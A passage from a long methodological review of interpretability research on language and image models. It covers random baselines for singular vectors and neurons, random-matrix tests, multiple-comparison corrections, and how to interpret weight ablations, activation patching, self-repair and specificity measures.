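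Blind labellers can then read the original and rotated vectors. If they find themes equally often in both, the subspace may be meaningful, but the SVD's axes within it are not. If they find themes much more often in the originals, the axes are more interpretable than typical mixtures. Some particular mixture could still be more interpretable than either, so the baseline doesn't fully address the critics' suspicion that GPT-2 computes along mixtures of singular vectors. Where two singular values are equal, the SVD doesn't determine the axes, and the original and rotated pairs should show themes equally often.

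Millidge and Black did not run this comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating interpretability findings as statistical claims, recommends a related comparison that rotates the whole residual stream at the layer under study. This rotation takes little compute on large models, but it is an easier baseline to beat because it also moves directions out of the busy subspace.

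### Neurons as a baseline

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an early comparison of neurons with random directions in activation space. In a network trained to read handwritten digits, they found the test images that most activated a given neuron, then ranked the images by the dot product of the layer's activations with a random vector. The top images within each set looked alike. They saw the same in AlexNet, a larger network for classifying photographs, and concluded that individual neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

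The evidence was a few rows of images, judged by eye, with captions such as "sensitive to lower left loop". In the digit images for random directions, one row is all 2s and another is almost all 5s, so the images in each row may have little in common beyond the digit. A network that sorts images into ten classes tends to group its activations by class, so the extreme images along almost any direction will come from one or two groups. If random directions pass a test as easily as neurons do, passing it doesn't support a claim about either.

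Later work gave a reason to expect neurons to be more interpretable than random directions. A basis is privileged if something in the architecture singles out its axes. Many networks apply a function to each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on which axes the ReLU is applied along, so the neuron basis is privileged. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, note that researchers had informally explained interpretable neurons in this way, and offer a more formal argument.

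Single neurons in an MLP layer are a more demanding baseline than single coordinates of the residual stream, because a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately but not to each coordinate. Outperforming residual-stream coordinates may therefore be little stronger evidence of interpretability than outperforming random directions.

Klindt and colleagues also replaced judgement by eye with a score, the average similarity between the five images that most excite a direction, as measured by another image network. They checked this measure against an experiment in which people saw images that strongly or weakly excited a neuron and then guessed which of two new images would excite it strongly. The measure agreed reasonably well with people's choices for early layers and less well for later ones. In an early layer with 256 neurons, directions found by clustering the activations scored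 higher than both the neurons and the principal components.

Some directions seem more readable than neurons, though part of the margin comes from the method. Clustering groups images with similar activations, and the score is higher for directions whose top images are similar.

Comparisons between weight directions and neurons are often informal. Millidge and Black thought most neurons' output weights looked unreadable when projected into tokens, but they gave a count only for singular vectors. Having the same judges read a shuffled, unmarked set of both would settle which are more readable. Single weights are an easy baseline to beat in ordinary networks, where Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable labels for very few of them, but a harder one in weight-sparse networks.

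### Running the procedure on an untrained network

By 2018, researchers were testing methods for explaining image classifiers on networks that had not learned to classify images. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) found that several methods for explaining a single prediction gave visually and quantitatively similar results for trained and randomly initialised networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. Only two of them fully passed its checks, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Many produced sensible-looking maps of a digit even for a network trained on random labels, which could do no better than guess.

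The name "dead salmon" comes from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some points in the scan seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term for any analysis that produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

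The paper's remedy is to run the whole method on B randomised copies of the network. If T is the score on the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

The experiments apply this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

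The random copies do well because the words themselves carry much of the information, and it survives a pass through random layers. One example is a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) already account for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduce this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raise it to slightly above 45%. Only the difference between the trained and random networks is evidence of what the layers learned.

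Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show that a good average score for automatic labels is not enough either. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active units out of many. A language model labelled 100 units per autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in passages of text.

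In many settings the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference.

However, units in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A label like "the word 'bank'" can be accurate and score well without describing anything the network learned. A comparison of label scores should therefore also report how many different tokens activate each component.

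These results concern activations, and how far they apply to weights depends on the method. L3D, the Fisher factorisation of Matena and Raffel, and parameter decomposition all fit their directions to a network's behaviour on data. They could therefore pick up patterns in the text even if the network had learned nothing, which makes an untrained network a demanding baseline for them. The SVD doesn't use any text, and an untrained matrix has random singular vectors, so running it on an untrained network adds little to the Gaussian control.

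How the weights are randomised also matters. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and these networks resembled the trained one more closely than the model with its actual starting weights did. They suspect this is because the weights kept their trained size. Shuffling the entries within each matrix would match the trained values even more closely. When labels come from projecting vectors into tokens, the trained unembedding matrix should be kept, because no vector gives a themed list once related words have unrelated rows. Tests based on the rise in loss don't transfer well to an untrained network, because its loss is already very high.

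### Random-matrix theory as a baseline

For the singular values themselves, mathematics supplies the random result without any sampling. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, m no larger than n, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its singular values ν then follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, with density

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π s² m ν) between ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m),

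and zero outside those edges. For a 1,024-by-4,096 matrix with s = 0.02, the edges are 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 and 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92. A singular value of 3 or of 0.2 in that matrix would be a clear departure.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, use the laws of random matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis". They also test single directions by comparing the entries of a weight matrix's singular vector with the distribution expected for a random matrix. That distribution is Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of entries. In a network trained to classify small photographs, most singular vectors were consistent with this distribution, and only those with the largest singular values departed from it.

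*Small Singular Values Matter* compares three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, with the law. In all three, the matrices that produce attention queries have singular values above the upper edge, while the attention output matrices stay much closer to the law. Some MLP matrices in each model also have singular values below the lower edge. In one such matrix in BERT, the singular vectors of the outliers at both ends have cosine similarities above 0.5 with a main direction of variation in the activations. The best match for a random vector would be about 0.12.

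The study then divides each matrix's singular values into tenths by size. It sets the same tenth to zero in every matrix of one type and measures the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth raises perplexity the most. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raises it more than removing most of the tenths in between.

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a particular task, makes the small singular values matter more. In the study, removing the smallest tenth from BERT after fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy sharply, while removing them before fine-tuning left accuracy about the same. Removing the largest tenth, whether before or after fine-tuning, left the model close to guessing. According to the abstract of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential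 part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

A departure from the law is evidence that training changed a component, but it doesn't show that anyone can name what the component does. The first singular vector in many GPT-2 matrices, for instance, mostly separates common tokens from rare ones. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, also changes the spectrum, so a departure may be unrelated to any particular content.

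Agreement with the law is equally limited evidence. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network trained to copy another network with random weights. A perfect copy has learned everything it could, yet its weights look random. The test on single vectors has a similar weakness, because a meaningful direction spread evenly over many coordinates may also have Gaussian-looking entries.

A large effect on accuracy doesn't prove that a removed component was learned, because trained layers can depend on random weights. In an appendix, *Small Singular Values Matter* describes an image classifier whose first two layers stayed at their random starting values while the rest trained. It reached 46% accuracy on ten classes, against 53.5% for a network with every layer trained. Removing 80% of the sum of the singular values in the first two layers lowered the partly frozen network's accuracy to chance,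 while the fully trained network kept about 50%. The later layers of the partly frozen network had come to depend on the details of the random weights.

### How many directions would pass by chance

Baselines give the chance that one meaningless direction passes, but studies test hundreds of directions. If all 960 directions that Millidge and Black examined had been meaningless, and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 48 would still have passed, enough to provide many convincing examples.

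The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/960, or one in 19,200, which keeps the chance of any false pass among the 960 tests to at most 5%. In the intruder test described earlier, with ten trials and a one-in-five chance of guessing right on each, a guesser scores eight or more about once in 12,800 attempts. That is too often to meet the threshold, so a component would have to score at least nine. The correction also requires many random comparisons. A p-value computed from B random draws cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws are enough for one test at the 5% level, but each of the 960 directions would need at least 19,199.

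The Bonferroni correction is too strict if the aim is to find a useful set of directions and a few mistakes are tolerable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false passes among the accepted directions. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/960, and accepts the first k directions. If 300 directions qualify, the threshold is about 0.016 instead of 0.00005.

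A claim about the share of directions that are interpretable needs a different adjustment. If 70% of the real directions pass and 50% of meaningless ones would, the share with real themes is about (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 40%, assuming that every direction with a real theme passes. Millidge and Black's figure of 70 to 80% for GPT-3's labels can't be adjusted this way because nobody knows how often GPT-3 would have passed lists from a suitable baseline.

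All these corrections require counting every attempt. A researcher who tries 20 settings, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false pass if the attempts are independent. Attempts also include reading both ends of a token list, changing the number of tokens, dropping a layer that doesn't fit the result, and moving the threshold. Papers rarely list these.

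This is the main argument for choosing the directions to be tested, the baseline, the threshold and any exclusions in advance. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue more broadly for stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and say that reliance on intuition has already led the field to misleading conclusions. Fixing everything at the start would make exploration impossible, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A researcher can explore some layers freely, write down the test criteria, and then test the remaining layers once.

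### The tiled-SVD suite

*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* describes its tests as pre-registered and reports 182 passes out of 182. The method cuts a weight matrix into blocks of columns, called tiles, and takes the SVD of each one. The study applies it to seven matrices in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. It tests whether the resulting components are directions that the network uses on real text, and does not claim that people can name them.

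The main score is the average share of a layer's squared output that lies along u, minus the share along a random direction. The study compares tiled components with the same number of ordinary singular components, large columns of the matrix and random vectors. Using the same number of each is good practice, and so is ignoring a score computed within each tile, because single columns score close to the maximum on it by construction.

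The comparison puts the ordinary SVD at a disadvantage, because the shares of output along orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than 1. At the default settings, an attention output matrix gives eight components, so the ordinary singular vectors can average at most 1/8, or 0.125. In the layers the paper tabulates, they average between 0.055 and 0.102, which is not far below that limit. Components from different tiles need not be orthogonal, and they average as much as 0.383, which is possible only if several of them point in similar directions. Much of tiling's advantage may therefore come from counting one strong output direction several times.

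The random baseline is also weak, because it uses unstructured unit vectors. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream captures about 0.04% of the output. To pass, a component has to score only 0.5 percentage points above the random direction, or 0.2 for some matrices. Most of the tabulated tiled components pass easily, but so would almost any vector pointing into the part of the space where the layer's output is concentrated.

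A second kind of test adds a multiple of u to the residual stream and compares the change in the token scores with the projection of u into tokens. The layer passes if the rank correlation between the two is at least 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement, or if their top-20 lists share about two tokens. This test was not run on random directions. Near the end of the network, adding any vector to the stream should change the scores roughly in line with that vector's projection, so the correlation of 0.91 in the last MLP layer may be weak evidence about the component.

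Only 40 of the 182 cases had to pass that test. It doesn't apply to the five matrix types that don't write to the residual stream, and the study waives it for the first six layers, where agreement was often weak. The paper justifies the waiver by noting that agreement rose with depth, so the rule was based partly on the results. Two of the seven matrix types also failed in their original form. The study replaced them with versions that account for the surrounding computation, and applied lower thresholds to some of the scores.

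Finally, the program searches over tile sizes and alternative versions of some matrices, and "keeps the best passing trial". If a case with nothing to find had a 20% chance of passing any one trial, it would have a 59% chance of passing at least one of four independent trials. The paper doesn't give the number of trials per case, so readers can't correct for them. It also doesn't report running the same search on an untrained Gemma, which would have shown how many of the 182 cases pass when the network has learned nothing.

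## Removing a direction and measuring the effect

To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the weights along it and run the network again. The effect depends on the direction, how far the weights move along it, and how the rest of the network responds.

### Subtracting, scaling and moving

Scaling a singular component σuvᵀ by a factor k replaces its matrix W with W − (1 − k)σuvᵀ. A factor of 0.5 halves the component, 2 doubles it, and 0 removes it (full ablation). For a direction d in the space of all the weights, the researcher instead moves the weights a chosen distance α along d.

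When an activation x enters the edited matrix, the output lacks the term σ(v·x)u and is otherwise unchanged. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves more generally that removing any one direction from the inputs to a component's output matrix deletes exactly one term from what the component adds to the residual stream. Overwriting the component's output during the run, without changing the weights, gives the same result. Experiments that ablate a single component's activations are therefore also evidence about the effects of editing its weights.

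The natural way to remove a singular component σuvᵀ is to set σ to zero. The other components have input directions orthogonal to v and output directions orthogonal to u, so the edited matrix ignores any input along v and produces no output along u. Multiplying the edited matrix by v should therefore give zero, which is a quick check on the code. This check is useful because some software stores matrices transposed, and swapping u and v in a square matrix produces no error message.

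A Hessian eigenvector d comes from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights θ, so it describes a way of changing the network rather than a part of it. Subtracting (θ·d)d sets the weights' component along d to zero, but the curvature gives no reason to choose zero as the endpoint. Suppose that θ·d was 0.7 at the random start of training and is 0.8 at the end. Moving it to zero covers a distance of 0.8, while undoing the effect of training along d covers only 0.1. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from the trained weights, the first edit raises it 64 times as much as the second. Researchers who report ablating an eigenvector therefore need to state the reference point, such as zero, the initial weights or the weights before fine-tuning. It is often clearer to move the weights a small distance α in both directions along d and report α.

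Even the natural zero of a singular component can be far from anything the network normally computes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure the strength of an ablation by comparing two matched prompts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false version of it. On their scale, 3 is a dose of +1, the midpoint, 2, is a dose of 0, and 1 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2, well beyond the false statement's −1. If the two activations had been 3 and −3, zero would have been the midpoint, a dose of 0. Replacing an activation with its average over a data set, or with its value on another input, also gives a dose that depends on the data. The same is true of a singular component, with v·x in place of the neuron's activation.

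### How much a small move raises the loss

Along the line θ + αd, the loss depends only on α. At α = 0 its slope is g·d, where g is the gradient of the loss, and its second derivative is dᵀHd. For a small move, Taylor's theorem gives

ΔL ≈ α g·d + ½α²dᵀHd.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, which leaves the second term. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, that term is ½α²λ.

A random direction d can be written as c₁e₁ + … + cₙeₙ, where the e's are the n eigenvectors of H. Then dᵀHd = c₁²λ₁ + … + cₙ²λₙ. The squares of the c's sum to 1 and, because the direction is random, all have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The expected rise is therefore ½α² tr(H)/n, where tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues.

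Suppose a network has n = 1,000,000 weights, and its Hessian H has trace tr(H) = 1,000 and leading eigenvalue λ = 50. Moving the weights by α = 0.1 along the leading eigenvector raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 50 = 0.25. Along a random direction, the average curvature is tr(H)/n = 0.001, so the same move raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000005 on average, which is 50,000 times less. The leading eigenvector is by definition the direction of highest curvature, so this gap is no evidence that it has an interpretable function.

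Checking which outputs change is more informative than measuring the average loss, because a rise of 0.25 in the average could be a rise of 0.25 on every token, or a rise of 25 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. The researcher can compute the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at each position, then check whether the large values fall where they should if the label is correct. Comparisons between directions are fairer if each direction raises the average loss by the same amount. With the numbers above, the parameters would have to move about 224 times as far along a random direction as along the eigenvector, and the quadratic approximation might not hold at that distance. Another leading eigenvector is a more practical comparison.

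Researchers rarely stop training at an exact minimum, so the term α g·d may not be zero. Averaging the changes in loss at +α and −α cancels this term. The formula also covers ablating a singular component, with d = uvᵀ and α = −σ, but σ may be far too large a step for the approximation to hold, so the reliable way to measure the effect of a full ablation is to run the ablated network.

### Necessity and sufficiency

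Ablating a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. A component is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own. To test sufficiency, a researcher can ablate everything else or use activation patching, which means recording the component's activation on input A and inserting it while the network processes input B. If the network then gives the answer for B that it would have given for A, the component was sufficient to switch the answer.

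Khemais shows that patching and ablation measure different quantities. In a simplified network, each component i adds an amount cᵢ(x) to a score whose sign determines the answer. Patching component i from input A into input B changes B's score by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B), while ablating it changes B's score by −cᵢ(B). Patching depends on the difference between two inputs and ablation on the component's level at one, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

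For example, suppose each of three components adds 1 to the score on A and −0.5 on B, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 on both. The scores are 3.5 for A and −1 for B. Patching any one component's value from A into B raises B's score by 1.5, to 0.5, which changes the answer. Ablating any one component raises B's score by only 0.5, to −0.5, which is too little to change the answer. Patching one component is therefore sufficient to switch the answer on B, even though no single component is necessary for the original answer. Ablation changes the answer on B only when all three components are ablated.

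Khemais found a milder version of this disagreement in a small trained transformer. Patching the output of the first MLP layer switched the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the corresponding weights still left the network correct on 57% of inputs in the receiving format, the inputs that depended most directly on those weights.

### Redundancy and compensation

A small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. If a network takes the larger of two equal contributions, removing either one has no effect, but removing both removes the whole signal.

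Single ablations can also understate importance even when nothing in the network compensates. Suppose two components each add 1 to an output that should be 2, and the loss is the squared error. Removing either one raises the loss from 0 to 1, but removing both raises it to 4, twice the sum of the separate effects. In the second-order expansion, moving along two directions at once adds a cross-term, α₁α₂d₁ᵀHd₂, which is zero for two Hessian eigenvectors but usually not for two singular components.

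*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) measures how large such interactions can be in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. These models combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Removing all the blocks of one type had 3.7 to 8.4 times the effect of removing each block alone and adding up the results. Random changes of the same size to the same blocks compounded much less, so the blocks' particular content matters. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, random changes reproduced most of the excess when they were related to each other in the same way as the real changes. The study removed whole blocks, so its ratios may not apply to single directions.

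Later layers can also make up for the damage, which researchers call self-repair. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, list several known forms:

- In the "Hydra effect", ablating one attention layer changes what later layers do, and they restore part of the output.
- Backup heads take over when a head that copies names is ablated.
- Copy-suppressing heads lower the score of the token the network is about to predict, so they push less hard when an earlier ablation makes that token less likely.
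- Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair is opposition that was present before the ablation. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the activations of these neurons in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, including neurons and singular directions.

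Within the range of normal activations, the contributions of 68 of the 81 directions changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which pushed harder against the verdict as the core signal grew. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others reasonably well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a bend instead of a line. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights raise or lower truth-related words, so the share of counterweights is weak evidence about other directions or tasks.

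Suppose one component adds 4 to a score and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the first component removes both effects, so the score falls by 2. This drop correctly measures how much the network's output depends on the first component, but it is only half of that component's direct contribution. To measure the direct contribution, a researcher can hold the later layers at their original activations during the ablation.

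### Damage that comes from the edit itself

Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. Later layers were trained with the component present in the residual stream, so removing it can give them inputs unlike any they received in training. If they then produce nonsense, the measured damage includes their failure as well as the loss of whatever the component computed.

Kousar and Zia tested whether the damage from ablating a block depends on what the block computes. They replaced each block's output with its average, then repeated the experiment with the entries of that change shuffled. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to the block's computation. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the blocks, the real ablation did between −0.044 and 0.016 percentage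 points more damage. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones. Part of this difference arises because single blocks matter so little in MambaVision, where ablating one lowers accuracy by an average of at most 0.34 points in any of the three model sizes. Still, ranking MambaVision's blocks by ablation damage would mostly rank places in the network by their sensitivity to a disturbance.

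A direction that has already failed validation is a useful negative control. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ablated one such activation direction and detected no change in how often a model abandoned correct answers.

Interactions between parts can push the measured effect either way. In a transformer block, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has written to it. Suppose the stream is r and an ablation removes η from an attention head's output. The MLP now receives r − η. If M stands for the normalisation step and the MLP together, the MLP's output changes by

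M(r − η) − M(r),

although nobody edited the MLP. Khemais calls this the interaction term. It is approximately the derivative of M at r, applied to −η, with an error that shrinks with the square of the size of η if the curvature of M is bounded. The term vanishes if the researcher ablates only the MLP, because the attention head in the same block has already done its work.

### Testing the theory on small transformers

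Khemais tested these ideas on five four-layer transformers trained to look up values. Each input contains three key-value pairs, then a marker and a token. With marker A, the token is a key, and the network should return its value. With marker B, a fixed substitution has replaced the key with another token, so the network has to reverse the substitution before looking up the value.

The theory predicts when an ablation will make the network treat both formats alike. Suppose the removed components add 2 to the score on an input in format A and −2 on the matching input in format B, while everything else adds 1 to both. The original scores are 3 and −1. After the ablation both are 1, so the network processes both inputs as format A, and its errors on format B are systematic instead of random. In the simplified model, both scores equal the original average exactly when the removed contributions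 are equal and opposite and the remaining ones are the same on both inputs.

In one of the trained networks, ablating a single attention head made the network wrongly reverse the substitution on 93% of format A inputs, while it stayed correct on 96% of format B inputs. Ablating the same head together with the MLP in its block had the opposite effect. The network wrongly took the token at face value on 98% of format B inputs and was almost always correct on format A. Someone who ran only one of these experiments could easily have misidentified the head's role.

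The exact conditions never hold in a real network, so Khemais also derived a version with tolerances. That version guaranteed a collapse in only 10% of the cases tested, but a collapse occurred in 44.5%, so the guarantee is too conservative to be useful on most pairs, at least in these networks.

The size of the interaction was more informative. Khemais compared the score that the simplified model predicts after each ablation with the score of the network whose weights were actually changed. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, larger gaps between the two scores went with worse predictions of the network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 combinations suggested a clean threshold between good and bad predictions, but when Khemais applied it unchanged to all 39, nine broke the rule, including six of the 25 new ones. Khemais then withdrew the threshold. Another network,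 trained on a different lookup task, gave a correlation of −0.90 over 15 combinations, but only after Khemais relaxed the rule for which components to include. The gap can help a researcher rank ablations by how far to trust the simplified, additive model, but there is no established cut-off, and all of these networks are tiny.

### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

Even when the theory is sound, the code may remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small. The heads in each layer share an output matrix that mixes their results before they are added to the residual stream. The program zeroed a slice of this matrix's output, which removed part of every head's contribution. The correct procedure is to zero one head's result before it enters the matrix, which is equivalent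 to deleting that head's columns.

Huang compared the two procedures on a copying task. The input is four common words followed by the first three again, and the network should predict the fourth. The effects of the 144 heads under the two procedures had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The faulty program ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking, so only a direct check on what it removed could have exposed the mistake.

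The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. It got none of the simple addition examples right, so its accuracy there could not fall. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. Similarly, if a network never gives the right answer on some type of text, unchanged accuracy doesn't show that ablating a direction in its weights had no effect there.

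Huang split 200 copying examples in half before measuring any effects, then used the first half only to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the second half to test them. Testing on separate examples matters because the largest of 144 noisy measurements tend to be overestimates. The ranking was stable here, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the halves. On the second half, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average.

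For comparison, random sets of five heads had an average effect of 0.029. Sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, excluding those heads, had an average effect of 0.051. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five. The layer-matched control is more useful because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where a disturbance passes through the most later computation.

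The effect was therefore real and repeatable, but Huang could not show that it was specific to copying. Setting the chosen heads to zero affected copying by 0.139 more than addition, a difference that 7.8% of random sets would match or exceed. In a larger run planned in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056, which 27.4% of random sets would match or exceed. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, did show a clear difference. Huang also acknowledges that setting a head to zero produces activations the network never saw in training, and did not repeat the experiment with average values or values from other inputs instead.

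### Masking singular directions inside heads and MLPs

Heads are large units, and each may do several things. *Beyond Components* applies the same kind of test to the singular components inside every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small. Its main task is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

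The method gives every singular component a mask between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, to minimize the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions plus a penalty on the total of the masks, which pushes most of them towards zero. A mask of zero removes a component entirely only in the matrices that determine where a head attends. In MLPs and in the matrices that determine what a head copies, a masked component instead acts on activations from a corrupted prompt that has a different correct answer.

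The paper reports results for three tasks, including a greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years, and a pronoun task, in which it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Task | Components masked | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
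| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

On the indirect-object task, keeping about 9% of the components preserves most of the behaviour, though accuracy falls by nine percentage points. The paper also reports that the chosen components reproduce the model's predictions much better than random components or those with the largest singular values. The heads that earlier research linked to the task, including those that copy names, tend to have higher mask values. The paper calls the effect of masking on the other two tasks minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact-match score of 0.33 on the greater-than task.

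These tests show whether a whole set of components is sufficient. They don't show that any one component is necessary, and a different set might work equally well. They also test sufficiency only against the corrupted prompt, which still supplies the sentence structure and everything else the two prompts share. The 9% are enough to carry the difference between the prompts, but they might produce very little if the other 91% were set to zero.

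One component in the pronoun task has a singular value of 22.07 and the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "her", yet its mask is almost exactly zero. Its average activation is 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so swapping one kind of prompt for the other changes its output by only about 0.4. Subtracting σuvᵀ from the weights would remove a push towards feminine words of about 17 units on average from both kinds of prompt. The low mask shows that the component doesn't distinguish men from women, but it doesn't show that the model could do without it.

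*Beyond Components* also edits the pronoun components directly. It replaces their activations with the averages for the opposite gender and adds the resulting change to the residual stream at the end of the network. At normal strength, this turned 83.5% of the "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions into "he". At double strength the figures were 100% and 67%, and at five times normal strength both were 100%. The main text reports that such edits flip the predictions with perfect accuracy, but of these three strengths, only the highest did so for both pronouns. The results at normal strength are better evidence of what the components do in the unedited model, and they support a much stronger claim about the "he" predictions than about the "she" predictions.

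## Whether the effect is confined to the inputs the label names

A specificity test measures how much of a direction's effect falls on the inputs its label names. The test is needed because ablating a component labelled "names of cities" might harm predictions on recipes and computer code as badly as predictions about Lagos.

### Sorting the inputs before the edit

Before changing any weights, the researcher uses the label to sort a body of text into named inputs, near misses and everything else. For "names of cities", the named inputs might be the positions where a city's name comes next. Near misses resemble these but don't fit the label, such as positions before a river's or company's name, or before "Paris" used as a person's first name. Everything else includes recipes and computer code.

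The near misses are the most informative group. If an ablation damages predictions of "Lagos" but not predictions of computer code, the labels "names of cities", "place names" and "capitalised words" all fit the result, and only the names of rivers and companies can distinguish between them. Researchers have to sort the inputs before the edit because anyone who finds damage on river names will be tempted to widen the label to "place names". The wider label may be correct, but it needs a test on new text.

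The researcher then runs the original and edited networks and averages the KL divergence between their predictions within each group. The average change in loss is less suitable on its own, because increases on some tokens can cancel decreases on others. Attention can carry an effect from one token to later ones, so the researcher should decide in advance which group the tokens just after a city's name belong to.

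To compare two directions at matched strength, the researcher can scale each edit until both have the same effect on the named inputs, then compare their effects elsewhere. Repeating the comparison at several strengths also helps. For small moves, doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence in all three groups, so the ratios between them stay the same. Larger moves can change the ratios. For example, once an edit has pushed a token's probability close to 1 on the named inputs, a stronger version can raise it little further but can still do more damage elsewhere.

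### Why the ratio of effects is not enough

A component can have a much larger effect on each input its label names and still have most of its total effect on other inputs. Suppose that "names of cities" covers 0.1% of tokens, and that ablating the component raises the loss by 1.0 nat on each of those tokens and by 0.002 nats on each of the others (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The effect per token is 500 times as large on the city names. But in a million tokens, the 1,000 city names account for 1,000 nats of the total increase in loss, while the other 999,000 tokens account for 1,998 nats, or two thirds of it.

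In general, if the label covers a fraction f of the inputs and the effect there is R times as large as elsewhere, the share of the damage inside the label is

fR / (fR + 1 − f).

With f = 0.001, R has to reach 999 before half of the damage falls inside the label, and 8,991 before nine tenths does.

The share of damage is also misleading on its own. If an edit affects every token equally, a label that covers 90% of all text will account for 90% of the damage, even though the ratio is only 1. A specificity test should report both the ratio and the share, because the ratio shows whether the direction matters more for the named inputs than for others, and the share shows how much of the direction's total effect the label describes.

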